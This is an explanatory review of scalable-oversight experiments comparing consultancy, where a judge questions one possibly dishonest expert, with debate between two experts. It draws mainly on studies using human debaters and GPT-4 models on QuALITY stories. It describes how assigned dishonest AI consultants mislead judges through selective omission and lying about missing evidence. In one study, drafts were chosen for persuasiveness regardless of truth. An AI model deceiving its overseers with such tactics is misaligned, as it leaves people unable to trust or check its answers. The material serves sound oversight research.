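# Questioning a single AI advocate in place of an opposing debater

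## One expert, one judge and hidden evidence

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Part of it is an old problem about testimony, in which someone must decide a question, only an expert has seen the evidence, and the expert may be arguing for the wrong answer. A client listening to a financial adviser is in this position, and so is a programmer who asks an AI model whether there is a flaw in a large body of code she has not read.

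Researchers have compared two arrangements for such cases. In consultancy, the judge (the person or model that must choose the answer) hears a single expert, the consultant, and may question it. In debate, the judge hears two experts with the same access to the evidence, who argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of AI oversight in 2018, hoping that neither expert could mislead the judge with a claim that the other could refute. Researchers later introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, and judges have generally done worse under it. Whether good questioning could close that gap is still unknown.

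### How the two protocols run

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) set out both protocols in the form that later experiments adapted. The experts were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, and in separate sessions GPT-4 took the expert's role. The expert has the full text of a short story, while the judge has only a question about it and two candidate answers, one of them correct.

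The judge begins a debate by stating how likely each answer seems. Both debaters then write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, the first debater and the second debater take turns until the judge ends the debate. Each debater has 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which may be quotation from the story. The judge also has 750 characters, and can use them to ask questions, explain how the argument looks so far, or tell one side what it still has to prove. At every turn the judge reports a probability for each answer, which the debaters can see, and the final probabilities are the verdict. The judge sees the two speeches in a round only after both are submitted, because the debater with the wrong answer often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal which answer is wrong.

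Consultancy keeps these rules but removes one expert. The judge still sees both answers, but the remaining expert, the consultant, defends only one. The judge and consultant take turns, and the consultant's limit doubles to 1,500 characters, including 500 of quotation, so that a round can contain as much argument and evidence as a round of debate.

The judge's score in either protocol is

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

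where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once on 50% scores −1. Ending at 90% on the right answer earns about −0.15 before the charge for time, and ending at 90% on the wrong one about −3.3, so the best policy on average is to report one's real belief. An expert's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge ends up giving to that expert's answer. Persuasion is the expert's whole task.

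Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models of the GPT-4 generation as the experts and fixed the length at three rounds. In each round, the two debaters write simultaneously, with up to 150 words each, while a consultant gets up to 300, so either transcript has at most 900 words. The judge reads the transcript of a standard debate without asking questions, but can comment after each round in a variant called interactive debate.

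### Why the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time

In these experiments, the researchers assign the consultant a side. Michael and colleagues did so at random, with even odds. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study in which models also played the judge, ran every question twice, with the consultant arguing once for each side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of judgments about COVID-19, also used an even split. A consultant assigned the wrong answer counts as dishonest, whatever tactics it uses.

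The arithmetic of this assignment matters for every result that follows. Let h be the share of honest consultants whom the judge believes, and d the share of dishonest ones whom the judge believes. The judge is right when believing an honest consultant or disbelieving a dishonest one, so with equal numbers of each

judge accuracy = ½h + ½(1 − d) = ½ + ½(h − d).

A judge who always believes the consultant has h = d = 1 and scores exactly 50%. So does a judge who never believes the consultant, or who believes honest and dishonest consultants at the same rate. To do better, the judge must believe honest consultants more often than dishonest ones. For example, a judge who believes 90% of honest consultants and 50% of dishonest ones scores 70%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, lists consultancy among the settings that can induce automation bias, the habit of accepting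 a machine's output unchecked. Under the even split, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer this way does no better than chance.

The design is based partly on how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true. Michael and colleagues built consultancy as a worst case of that process, with the dishonesty made explicit.

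The other reason is comparability with debate, which always has one advocate for each answer, so its judge starts with no information about which is right. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, proposed letting the consultant pick its own side. Julian Michael defended the even split in a comment on the essay. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by deferring to it on everything, without supervising anything, and the score would not measure the value of the exchange. Michael added that he would not want to use consultancy with a 50/50 assignment to answer questions in practice. Kenton and colleagues thought the even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. The dispute affects how much credit debate deserves for beating consultancy.

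### The reading task

Most of these experiments draw on one reading-comprehension dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which contains texts of up to 6,000 words. The oversight experiments use the part taken from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and every reader got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of context would settle. Of the four answers to each question, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers had most often chosen as the best distractor.

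Fiction limits how much judges can rely on what they already know. In a debate about a real war or a real drug, a judge's accuracy can partly reflect their education, but general knowledge can't tell them why an invented spy sold guns. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. Human judges in the experiments of Khan and colleagues still scored 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers, presumably because the wording of an answer can hint at its truth. Model judges scored 48% under the same conditions, which is reassuring because language models were probably trained on these public-domain stories.

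The stories are long enough to keep the judge dependent on the expert. They average 27,700 characters, and each round allows 500 characters of quotation, which is at most 1.8% of an average story. To see an average story in full, a judge would need about 55 rounds and would lose about 2.8 points to the time penalty, but would lose only 1 point by stopping immediately at 50%.

Quotations are the only evidence the judge can rely on. In the human experiments, the platform highlights passages copied word for word from the story. For the same purpose, Khan and colleagues gave their models a tool that looks for an exact match in the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marks each quote as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a check, an expert with the wrong answer could make up a different story in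 which that answer was right. With models as experts and judges, accuracy fell in both protocols when experts could argue but not quote. It rose well above the usual level when they could quote but not argue.

### What a quote can expose

A verified quote proves that certain words appear in the story, which is enough to catch many false statements. If a consultant claims that two characters never met, the judge may already have a passage where they meet, or can ask for the lines that support the claim and notice if the consultant provides none.

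A consultant can also mislead by selective omission. It says little or nothing false and quotes accurately, but leaves out whatever in the story counts against the answer it defends. In "The Cool War", one of the stories in Michael and colleagues' collection, the question is why a Soviet spy named Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. A dishonest consultant accurately quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." But Pashkov also pockets an invoice in the Cubans' room and later plants it in a stolen car, and the Cubans are arrested. The consultant disclosed the arrest but not the planting, and the judge gave the wrong answer a final probability of 60%. In a debate on the same question, the opposing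 debater quoted the passage about the car, and the judge gave the right answer 99%. Michael and colleagues say they cherry-picked these transcripts, so the pair shows how omission can mislead a judge but not how often it does. In their error analysis and in that of Khan and colleagues, the most common cause of wrong verdicts in consultancy was the judge's failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

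Nothing looks wrong in a transcript where the consultant has left out contrary evidence. Khan and colleagues note that when no such evidence turns up, the judge cannot tell whether the story contains none or the consultant is hiding it. Asking directly does not remove the doubt, because a dishonest consultant can lie and say there is none, and the judge has not seen the quote that would expose the lie. A debater can be just as selective, but faces an opponent who has read the same story and gains by quoting what was left out.

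### Who asks and who picks the side

"Consultancy" covers several arrangements, and the differences affect what an experiment can show about questioning. In interactive consultancy, the judge who gives the verdict also questions the consultant. In static consultancy, the judge only reads a finished transcript, which can still include questions. In the static version that Khan and colleagues ran, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a human judge read the exchange afterwards. Comparing the two versions therefore tests whether it helps for the human judge to ask the questions, rather than whether questioning helps at all.

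In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger proposed it mainly as a training scheme in which the consultant justifies its choice, a non-expert judge estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the estimate becomes the consultant's reward. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible should come to pick the true ones, even if it has no interest in the truth. If a false answer is easier to argue for, the same training favours the false answer. The 50% floor also disappears, because a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right exactly as often as the consultant is.

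### What questioning would have to achieve

Using a single expert is appealing for practical reasons. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that once a model is in use, its overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which has the structure of consultancy. The user can ask follow-up questions immediately. A debate needs a second expert of equal ability and a rival answer for it to defend, and providing them takes extra resources. The saving from using one expert is smaller than it looks, though, because human debates in the experiments of Michael and colleagues were only 68% as long as consultancies.

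Zhang and colleagues also count a question as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model answers. In their example, a conference organiser suspects that a schedule contains a conflict. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J, and further checks add to the evidence. A request for clarification has no such guarantee, though it may show where to look next. A judge working on a QuALITY story has no fixed records to consult, because every passage comes through the consultant.

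Whether questioning "recovers the accuracy of debate" can be put as a number. Khan and colleagues use a measure called performance gap recovered, which expresses a protocol's gain over an unaided judge as a share of the gain from reading the full text. The same form suits this comparison:

recovery = (Q − U) / (D − U)

Here Q is judge accuracy when the judge questions the consultant, U is accuracy when the judge hears the consultant's case without any questioning, and D is accuracy in debate. All three need the same questions, equally able experts, the same limits on text and quotation, and an even split between honest and dishonest consultants. If U were 70%, D 90% and Q 80%, questioning would have recovered half the gap between U and D. Full recovery means a value near 1. The gain should appear especially with dishonest consultants, because in those cases an opponent would have supplied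 the missing passage.

Small experiments can make recovery look better than it is. Michael and colleagues had 96 human consultancies. With that many, an accuracy of around 75% has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so the study could easily find no significant difference between questioning and debate even if there were a gap of several points.

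## Human judges questioning human experts

Michael and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare a judge who questions one expert with a judge who hears two. They held sessions at New York University from February to August 2023, with 19 participants who served as both experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive debating. Six belonged to the research team, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

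Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, and participants could not see who else was in a session until they had filled out a feedback form afterwards. Judges were paid by the hour regardless of their scores, so their reward for judging well was a high place on a leaderboard of average scores. The platform showed everyone the correct answer after each session, so judges could learn from their mistakes.

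The group completed 96 human consultancies, 154 human debates (one table in the paper counts 155), and 163 sessions in which GPT-4 took the expert's role. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, and each extra round lowered the judge's score by 0.05 points.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
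| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round, in characters (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Information gained per round, in bits | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

### A ten-point gap

With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04), just under the usual 5% threshold. The percentages in the paper's error analysis correspond to 25 wrong verdicts in consultancy and 24 in debate. One more correct verdict in consultancy would have raised p to about 0.07. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 21 points.

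Because the mix of judges differed between the protocols, Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for each judge's skill. The difference was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.0487). In that model, the odds of a correct verdict are half as high in consultancy as in debate. The researchers did not correct for comparing several conditions, although they had most expected this pair to differ.

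Neither protocol could have reached 100% accuracy, because some of the questions were flawed. After each session, the experts rated whether the answer marked as correct was in fact correct, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. Debate fell 8.5 points short of that ceiling, and consultancy fell 18.5 points short.

The evidence that debates finish sooner is much stronger (p < 0.0001). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0, which gives the 68% figure in the previous section. The difference in the amount of text is smaller. Debaters together wrote 1,319 characters per round and consultants 1,004, out of a possible 1,500 in both cases, so the experts wrote about 3,600 characters in an average debate and about 4,000 in an average consultancy.

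### Worse than a coin flip

Judges in consultancy scored −1.24 on average, below the −1 they would have scored by stopping immediately at 50% confidence. By the study's own measure, the average consultancy was not worth holding, which seems odd given that judges were right three times out of four.

The time penalty, about 0.2 points over four rounds, is part of the explanation, but without it the average would still be only about −1.04. A judge who reported 74% confidence in every verdict and was right 74% of the time would average about −0.83 before the penalty. The real judges did worse because they made too many confident mistakes, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily.

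The calibration figures fit this account. The researchers calculated calibration error by sorting final verdicts into bands by the judge's stated confidence, comparing the confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were correct, and averaging the differences. The error was 0.17 for human consultancy and 0.11 for human debate. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. Even in human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

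The information figures measure how far the judge's probability for the correct answer moved during a session. Settling a question between two equally likely answers takes one bit. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round of human debate, or about a quarter of a bit over an average session. In human consultancy they gained 0.01 bits per round, which is almost nothing even over four rounds. Many judges moved toward the right answer, but the losses from judges who moved confidently toward the wrong one nearly cancelled those gains.

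### Honest and dishonest consultants

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. If honest and dishonest consultancies were equally common, judges must have been right in 88% of the honest ones, since the average of 60% and 88% is 74%. In the notation of the previous section, h = 0.88 and d = 0.40.

Although judges heard only one side, they believed honest consultants more than twice as often as dishonest ones. Most of their mistakes came from believing dishonest consultants. With 48 sessions of each kind, the 40% failure rate with dishonest consultants gives about 19 wrong verdicts, and the 12% rate with honest ones gives about 6. Overall, judges accepted the consultant's answer 64% of the time, although it was correct only half the time.

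A dishonest consultant can't do better than 40% by refusing to answer anything and leaving the judge to guess, because the judge can see which answer the consultant is defending and would take a refusal as a sign of dishonesty. To win, the consultant has to keep talking and supply quotations that seem to support their answer.

### More quotation, less information

Consultants quoted 402 new characters of the story per round, compared with 362 from the two debaters combined, and consultancies ran for more rounds. By the end, judges had seen an average of 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates, yet debate judges reached better verdicts with 61% as much evidence.

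Michael and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how far a judge can trust what the experts write between the quotations. Nobody in the session can contradict a consultant, so the judge has little reason to believe a bare assertion, and the consultant has to support almost everything with text. In a debate, an assertion becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the same story and wants to refute it fails to do so. The judge can then accept it without seeing the passage behind it.

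A long story usually contains some lines that fit the wrong answer, especially when the researchers have picked the most tempting wrong answer. Honest and dishonest consultants can both fill 500 characters with genuine quotations that seem to support their case. If they can do so about equally well, the quotations hardly help the judge tell whether a consultant is honest, however many there are. In a debate, the judge also sees passages chosen by someone arguing for the opposite answer.

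Judges told the researchers that consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than debates, because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying outright or hiding something relevant. This probably also helps explain the extra rounds, because a judge who suspects that something is missing has a reason to keep asking, even when the answers aren't helping.

### Where the verdicts went wrong

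The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged it with one or more causes. The table gives the main causes as shares of the wrong verdicts in each protocol. The shares add up to more than 100% because a verdict could have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
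| Dishonest expert played on the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
| Honest expert failed to present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 8% | 25% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 4% | 8% |
| Expert did not respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Question or marked answer was faulty | 4% | 13% |

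Judges reached 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts in consultancy (52%) because they failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. These 13 make up roughly two-thirds of the 19 or so verdicts in which a dishonest consultant won.

Those 13 cases also suggest how much judges could gain from better questioning. Consultancy judges needed ten more correct verdicts to match debate's 84% accuracy, and reversing all 13 would have raised theirs to 87.5%. This calculation is optimistic because some of these verdicts also had other causes, and the judges could already ask whatever they liked. In some sessions a careful judge drew out the decisive passage over many rounds, but the researchers describe one such success as atypical.

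Missing evidence was a serious problem in debate too. In 46% of wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. These debaters wanted the judge to see the evidence, so Michael and colleagues expect debate to improve as experts become more skilled. They expect consultancy to get worse, because a more skilled dishonest consultant will hide evidence better. They concede that dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, and that their experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

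Several of the other debate errors look easy to fix. In a third of wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the other debater could reply. A rule requiring one more round would prevent this, but no equally simple change would make a dishonest consultant provide the right passage.

The error analysis also has a weakness, because the four researchers who did the tagging had all taken part in the experiment as debaters or judges and knew what the study was meant to test. They had to interpret whether a judge "could not extract" a passage or simply failed to ask for it, and that distinction matters for judging whether better questioning would have helped.

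### When the consultant was GPT-4

With GPT-4 as the expert, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 80% of consultancies and 78% of debates, and the two figures did not differ significantly from each other or from the results with human experts. In the model that adjusts for judge skill, GPT-4 consultancy did not differ significantly from human debate (p = 0.94). Taken alone, this result would support questioning a single expert.

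The difference between results for honest and dishonest consultants suggests a different explanation. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, believing it in only 13% of cases, and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. This reverses the pattern with human consultants. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, judges accepted GPT-4's answer only about 44% of the time.

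Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was bad at lying. When it told an obvious falsehood, or gave a good argument for the opposite answer when the judge asked for one, the judge had strong evidence that it was arguing for the wrong answer. An honest GPT-4 consultant could not offer equally strong evidence of its honesty, because a judge who found no lie could still wonder whether the model was hiding one. They add that training to be helpful and honest may have weakened GPT-4 as a dishonest consultant, and that they may not have found the best prompts for it.

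GPT-4 was also a poor advocate. As a consultant, it used about a third of its quotation allowance, and 26% of what it quoted repeated its earlier quotations, compared with 2% for human consultants. As a debater, it repeated itself even more, and judges rated it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. An opponent who barely responds to the other side adds little, which may be why debate with GPT-4 did no better than consultancy.

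Some judges were much better than others in GPT-4 consultancy, where the estimated variation in judge skill was about nine times as large as in human consultancy. That would make sense if success depended on knowing how to expose when a language model is defending a wrong answer, which only some judges had learned.

A follow-up project at the university ran into the same weakness. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes pilots in which five people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from a model that might be arguing for the wrong one. With GPT-4-Turbo, they were right in all ten consultancies and eight of ten debates. With Claude 3 Opus and harder questions, they were right in nine consultancies and eight debates. One dishonest consultant defended its answer with the "metaphorical" meaning of the code. Claude refused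 to help when the prompt contained any hint of misleading someone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to arguing for the correct answer.

The team dropped the project and took the judges' high accuracy in consultancy as a sign that the test was invalid, because the models could not deceive anyone. That is probably right for these pilots, given how poor the arguments were. But applying this reasoning as a general rule would be unfair to consultancy, since every success could then be attributed to a consultant who lies badly. A fair test needs separate evidence that the dishonest consultant is competent, such as a high rate of deceiving judges who cannot ask questions.

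The GPT-4 results also provide only limited evidence about the effect of skill. Michael and colleagues note that judges were more accurate in debate with trained human debaters than with GPT-4 (84% compared with 78%), but less accurate in consultancy (74% compared with 80%). This pattern would be expected if skill helps debate and harms consultancy. But neither difference is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than their skill at arguing.

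### Late start and uneven practice

The researchers did not assign sessions to the protocols fully at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023, developed consultancy only in June, and added GPT-4 to the platform in July. Participants joined and left over those months, and some worked much faster than others, so the protocols had different mixes of judges and experts.

This could have biased the comparison in either direction. When regular feedback sessions began, participants had a lot of experience with human debates but were still learning how to conduct a consultancy. Inexperience may have kept judges from asking the right questions, which would make consultancy look worse than it is. But consultancy judges also had months of general practice with the platform and the scoring, and the feedback sessions concentrated on consultancy and on GPT-4. Dishonest consultants got advice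 in those sessions too. The statistical control for judges can't remove this possible bias, because it adjusts for who the judge was, not for how much practice they had in each protocol.

The significance tests also treat every session as independent, although the researchers drew several questions from each story and used some questions more than once. They checked whether verdicts on the same story or question tended to be similar and found little sign of it. But there were fewer than two human consultancies per story on average, so the check could have missed a moderate effect.

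Judges also varied in ability. The two best judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. An opponent may be most useful to judges who can follow the exchange. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested current models on code, logic and math and found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judging model was above a certain capability level.

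The task was also narrow. Judges had no prior opinions about the stories, and the experts' only advantage was having read them. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the study's lead author named the single domain as a caveat and said that Google DeepMind's tests on other kinds of tasks had not given positive results for debate. However, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found a similar gap between debate and consultancy, about ten points, with human judges and AI experts.

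### An opponent's value, with questions held constant

The main limitation for judging whether questioning can replace an opponent is that judges could question the experts in both protocols. The ten-point gap therefore measures what an opponent adds when the judge can already ask questions, not what the questions add.

The study gives D = 84% and Q = 74% for the recovery formula in the previous section, but it has no value for U, the accuracy of a judge who hears the consultant without asking anything. The published results are compatible with a U of 60%, which would mean questioning recovered 14 of 24 points, or 58% of the gap. They are also compatible with a U of 73%, which would mean it recovered one point of 11, or 9%.

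Some informal evidence suggests that questions help in debate. In early pilots, the researchers tried debates without interaction between the judge and the debaters. Judges were sometimes left with basic confusions that nobody addressed, and debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered a point well enough. The debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the case was. Earlier experiments by the same group, with debates of one or two turns and no questions from the judge, had found no significant benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues list the lack of interaction as one possible reason, but those debates were also shorter, and the judges had 90 seconds to look through the story themselves.

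An opponent argues for the other answer and also replies to the first expert, and this experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated them in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using a protocol called double consultancy. Two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both sets together. The experts were small Llama 3 models, and the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, asked no questions. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy.

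If that holds for people, the judge's main handicap in consultancy is never hearing a good case for the other answer, and the lack of rebuttals matters less. A judge can ask the consultant to make that case, but a consultant who does so convincingly gets a lower score.

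## Human judges questioning AI consultants

The New York experiment could not show whether questioning works because GPT-4 was too poor a liar. From November 2023 to January 2024, Khan and colleagues ran a larger comparison with GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of the model, and put considerable effort into making it persuasive. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, more than twice as many verdicts as there were sessions in the New York study.

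### A consultant selected for persuasion

At every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of its argument. A copy of the model without access to the story stood in for the judge and estimated how likely each draft was to win. The human judge saw only the draft with the highest estimate. The copy could not check the drafts against the story, so the procedure favoured persuasive arguments whether or not they were true. The same procedure selected the debaters' arguments.

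The consultant was told to answer the judge's questions in whatever way best supported its case, and to remember that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". It got the same instructions whether its answer was right or wrong, and it wasn't told which, though it had the whole story and could presumably often work this out.

Identical instructions also helped because models trained to be honest tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge's decision easy. When the researchers gave the dishonest side its own advice on how to deceive, the judge's accuracy went up, usually because the model admitted that its answer was wrong. They therefore chose prompts by how often the expert won and ignored how often the judge was right.

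### Choosing and assigning the judges

The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each person practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles, six in each of the study's four conditions, and saw the correct answer every time. In the second week, they judged 24 harder questions about science fiction stories without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then dropped nine people who often disagreed with the other judges or wrote poor explanations.

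The researchers did not select judges by accuracy on the hard questions, because they wanted a method that would still work where nobody has the correct answers. When they checked afterwards, ranking judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

In the main test, the software rotated the 47 questions through the four conditions so that each question appeared about equally often in each. It generated a new transcript for every session and picked the consultant's side at random. It did not give each judge an exactly even split of honest and dishonest consultants, because a judge who had just agreed with several in a row could then have guessed that the next one was probably lying. To correct for any imbalance, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

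This design avoids the uneven mix of judges and practice that weakened the New York study. But to limit learning effects, the researchers didn't tell judges after training whether their verdicts were right. This is a drawback for a study of questioning, because judges had little chance to find out which questions worked.

### Who asked the questions

Every session lasted three rounds, which left room for questions after the first and second. The four conditions differed in who asked them.

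| Condition | Who questioned the experts | Who gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | Human judge |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | Human judge |
| Interactive debate | Human judge | The same human judge |
| Interactive consultancy | Human judge | The same human judge |

The researchers told the GPT-4-Turbo questioner in static consultancy to ask about suspicious claims, probe weak reasoning and point out unverified quotes. It was free to ask for evidence for the other answer, but the suggested strategies did not include that.

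Both kinds of consultancy included questions, so comparing them does not measure how much questioning adds to a consultant's case. Measuring that would require a third kind, with the same judges, stories and selection of drafts, in which the consultant writes three speeches of up to 300 words and nobody asks questions. In a further condition, one person would ask the questions and another would read the transcript and give the verdict. This would show whether any benefit comes from better questions or from judges being able to pursue their own doubts.

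Such an experiment would have to be large. If questioning raised accuracy from 73% to 78%, researchers would need about 1,150 verdicts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is more than Khan and colleagues collected in all four conditions of their main test combined.

### Ten points again

Judges were right in 78% of consultancies and 88% of debates, the same 10-point gap as in the New York study with human experts. Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version (p = 0.048). The interactive result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, but the researchers had also run seven smaller experiments on other questions before the main test, and debate did better in every one that included both protocols.

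Those pilots also addressed the possibility that debate did better because it gave judges more to read. In the early ones, debates did produce more text than consultancies, because two experts were writing instead of one. From the sixth pilot on, consultants could write twice as many words per turn as each debater, and debate still did better.

Judges were equally accurate in static debate, where nobody asks questions, and interactive debate, where the judge can. This is the study's only comparison between questioning and no questioning. The result surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were most unsure about. Questions may have made no difference because the opposing debater already raises most of the objections a judge would think of, and can back them with quotes from the story. If so, the result is weak evidence about consultancy,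 where only the questioner raises objections.

The researchers did not directly test the effect of replacing an opponent with questions. That would mean comparing static debate, in which judges read two opposing debaters but cannot ask questions, with interactive consultancy, in which judges can question a single consultant. But judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate, so interactive consultancy trails both by the same amount.

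Debate was still more accurate than consultancy when the researchers counted only verdicts above a confidence cut-off, wherever they set it. In static debate, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Judges' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better in debates than in consultancies, though they tended to be underconfident in debates.

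### Human questions against GPT-4-Turbo's

Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the static and interactive versions of debate or consultancy. Their heading "More non-expert interaction does not improve accuracy" is a fair description of the debate result. It fits consultancy less well, because the interactive version changed who asked the questions but kept the number of questions the same.

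The study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit from human questions. Each condition had about 238 verdicts, so at accuracies near 78%, a difference between two kinds of consultancy would have to exceed seven percentage points to be statistically significant. That is most of the ten-point gap between consultancy and debate.

Judging by the p-values, the human questioners may have had a modest advantage. Accuracy was equal in the two kinds of debate and the conditions were about the same size, so the weaker p-value in the interactive comparison implies that consultancy was closer to debate there. If the p-values come from an ordinary two-sided test of proportions, the gap was roughly 11 points when GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and six or seven when the judge did. These estimates are rough because they are worked back from two p-values. The difference of four or five points between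 the two kinds of consultancy could also easily be chance, with a p-value of about 0.2. The data are consistent with human questions doing anything from adding nothing over a model's to closing much of the remaining gap.

The recovery formula from the first section still cannot be calculated. D is 88% and Q is 78%, but U is unknown because no judge heard an unquestioned consultant. Judges with no expert scored 60%, but this figure cannot be used for U because those judges heard no arguments and answered a different batch of 24 questions.

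### What went wrong in 161 verdicts

For each of the 161 wrong verdicts, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. The shares they report correspond to about 104 of these verdicts in consultancy and 57 in debate. As in the New York analysis, a verdict could have several causes. The table leaves out a few rare causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancy | Debate |
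|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Expert with the correct answer chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 5% | 26% |
| Correct answer depended on large inferences from the text | 4% | 14% |
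| Expert with the correct answer did not respond adequately to the opponent | – | 26% |
| Exchange was difficult to follow | 1% | 9% |

In about 77 of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge failed to extract key evidence. Khan and colleagues found that judges in these sessions asked for contrary evidence, often got none, and could not easily tell whether any existed. The experiment's instructions probably made this harder, because they told both honest and dishonest consultants to answer questions in the way that most helped their case.

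The share is well above the 52% in the New York study. Judges there could keep asking questions as long as they accepted the time penalty, and consultancies averaged four rounds. In this study, every judge had to decide after two questions. Different people also did the tagging, so the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

The label is partly misleading because the researchers combined static and interactive sessions. In static sessions, GPT-4-Turbo had asked all the questions, so the human judge had no chance to extract anything. Some of the 77 failures therefore followed a model's questions and others followed a person's, and the combined figures do not separate them.

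Consultancy judges would have needed about 47 fewer wrong verdicts to match debate, equal to about six in ten of the cases where evidence stayed hidden. In about 15 wrong verdicts, the judge simply trusted the consultant. These look easier to prevent, perhaps with a firmer warning, but preventing all of them would close less than a third of the gap.

In debate, the leading cause was honest experts choosing the wrong passages, often repeating a quote from an earlier round when a decisive one was available. As in New York, more skilled debaters could avoid many of these mistakes.

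The error shares also give a rough idea of how often judges erred with each kind of consultant. Only a dishonest consultant can hide contrary evidence, so dishonest consultants account for at least 77 of the 104 errors. Only an honest consultant can lose through poor quotes for the correct answer, so honest consultants account for at least 13. With around 238 sessions of each kind, dishonest consultants deceived the judge in about 32% to 38% of their sessions, and honest ones failed to convince the judge in about 5% to 11%.

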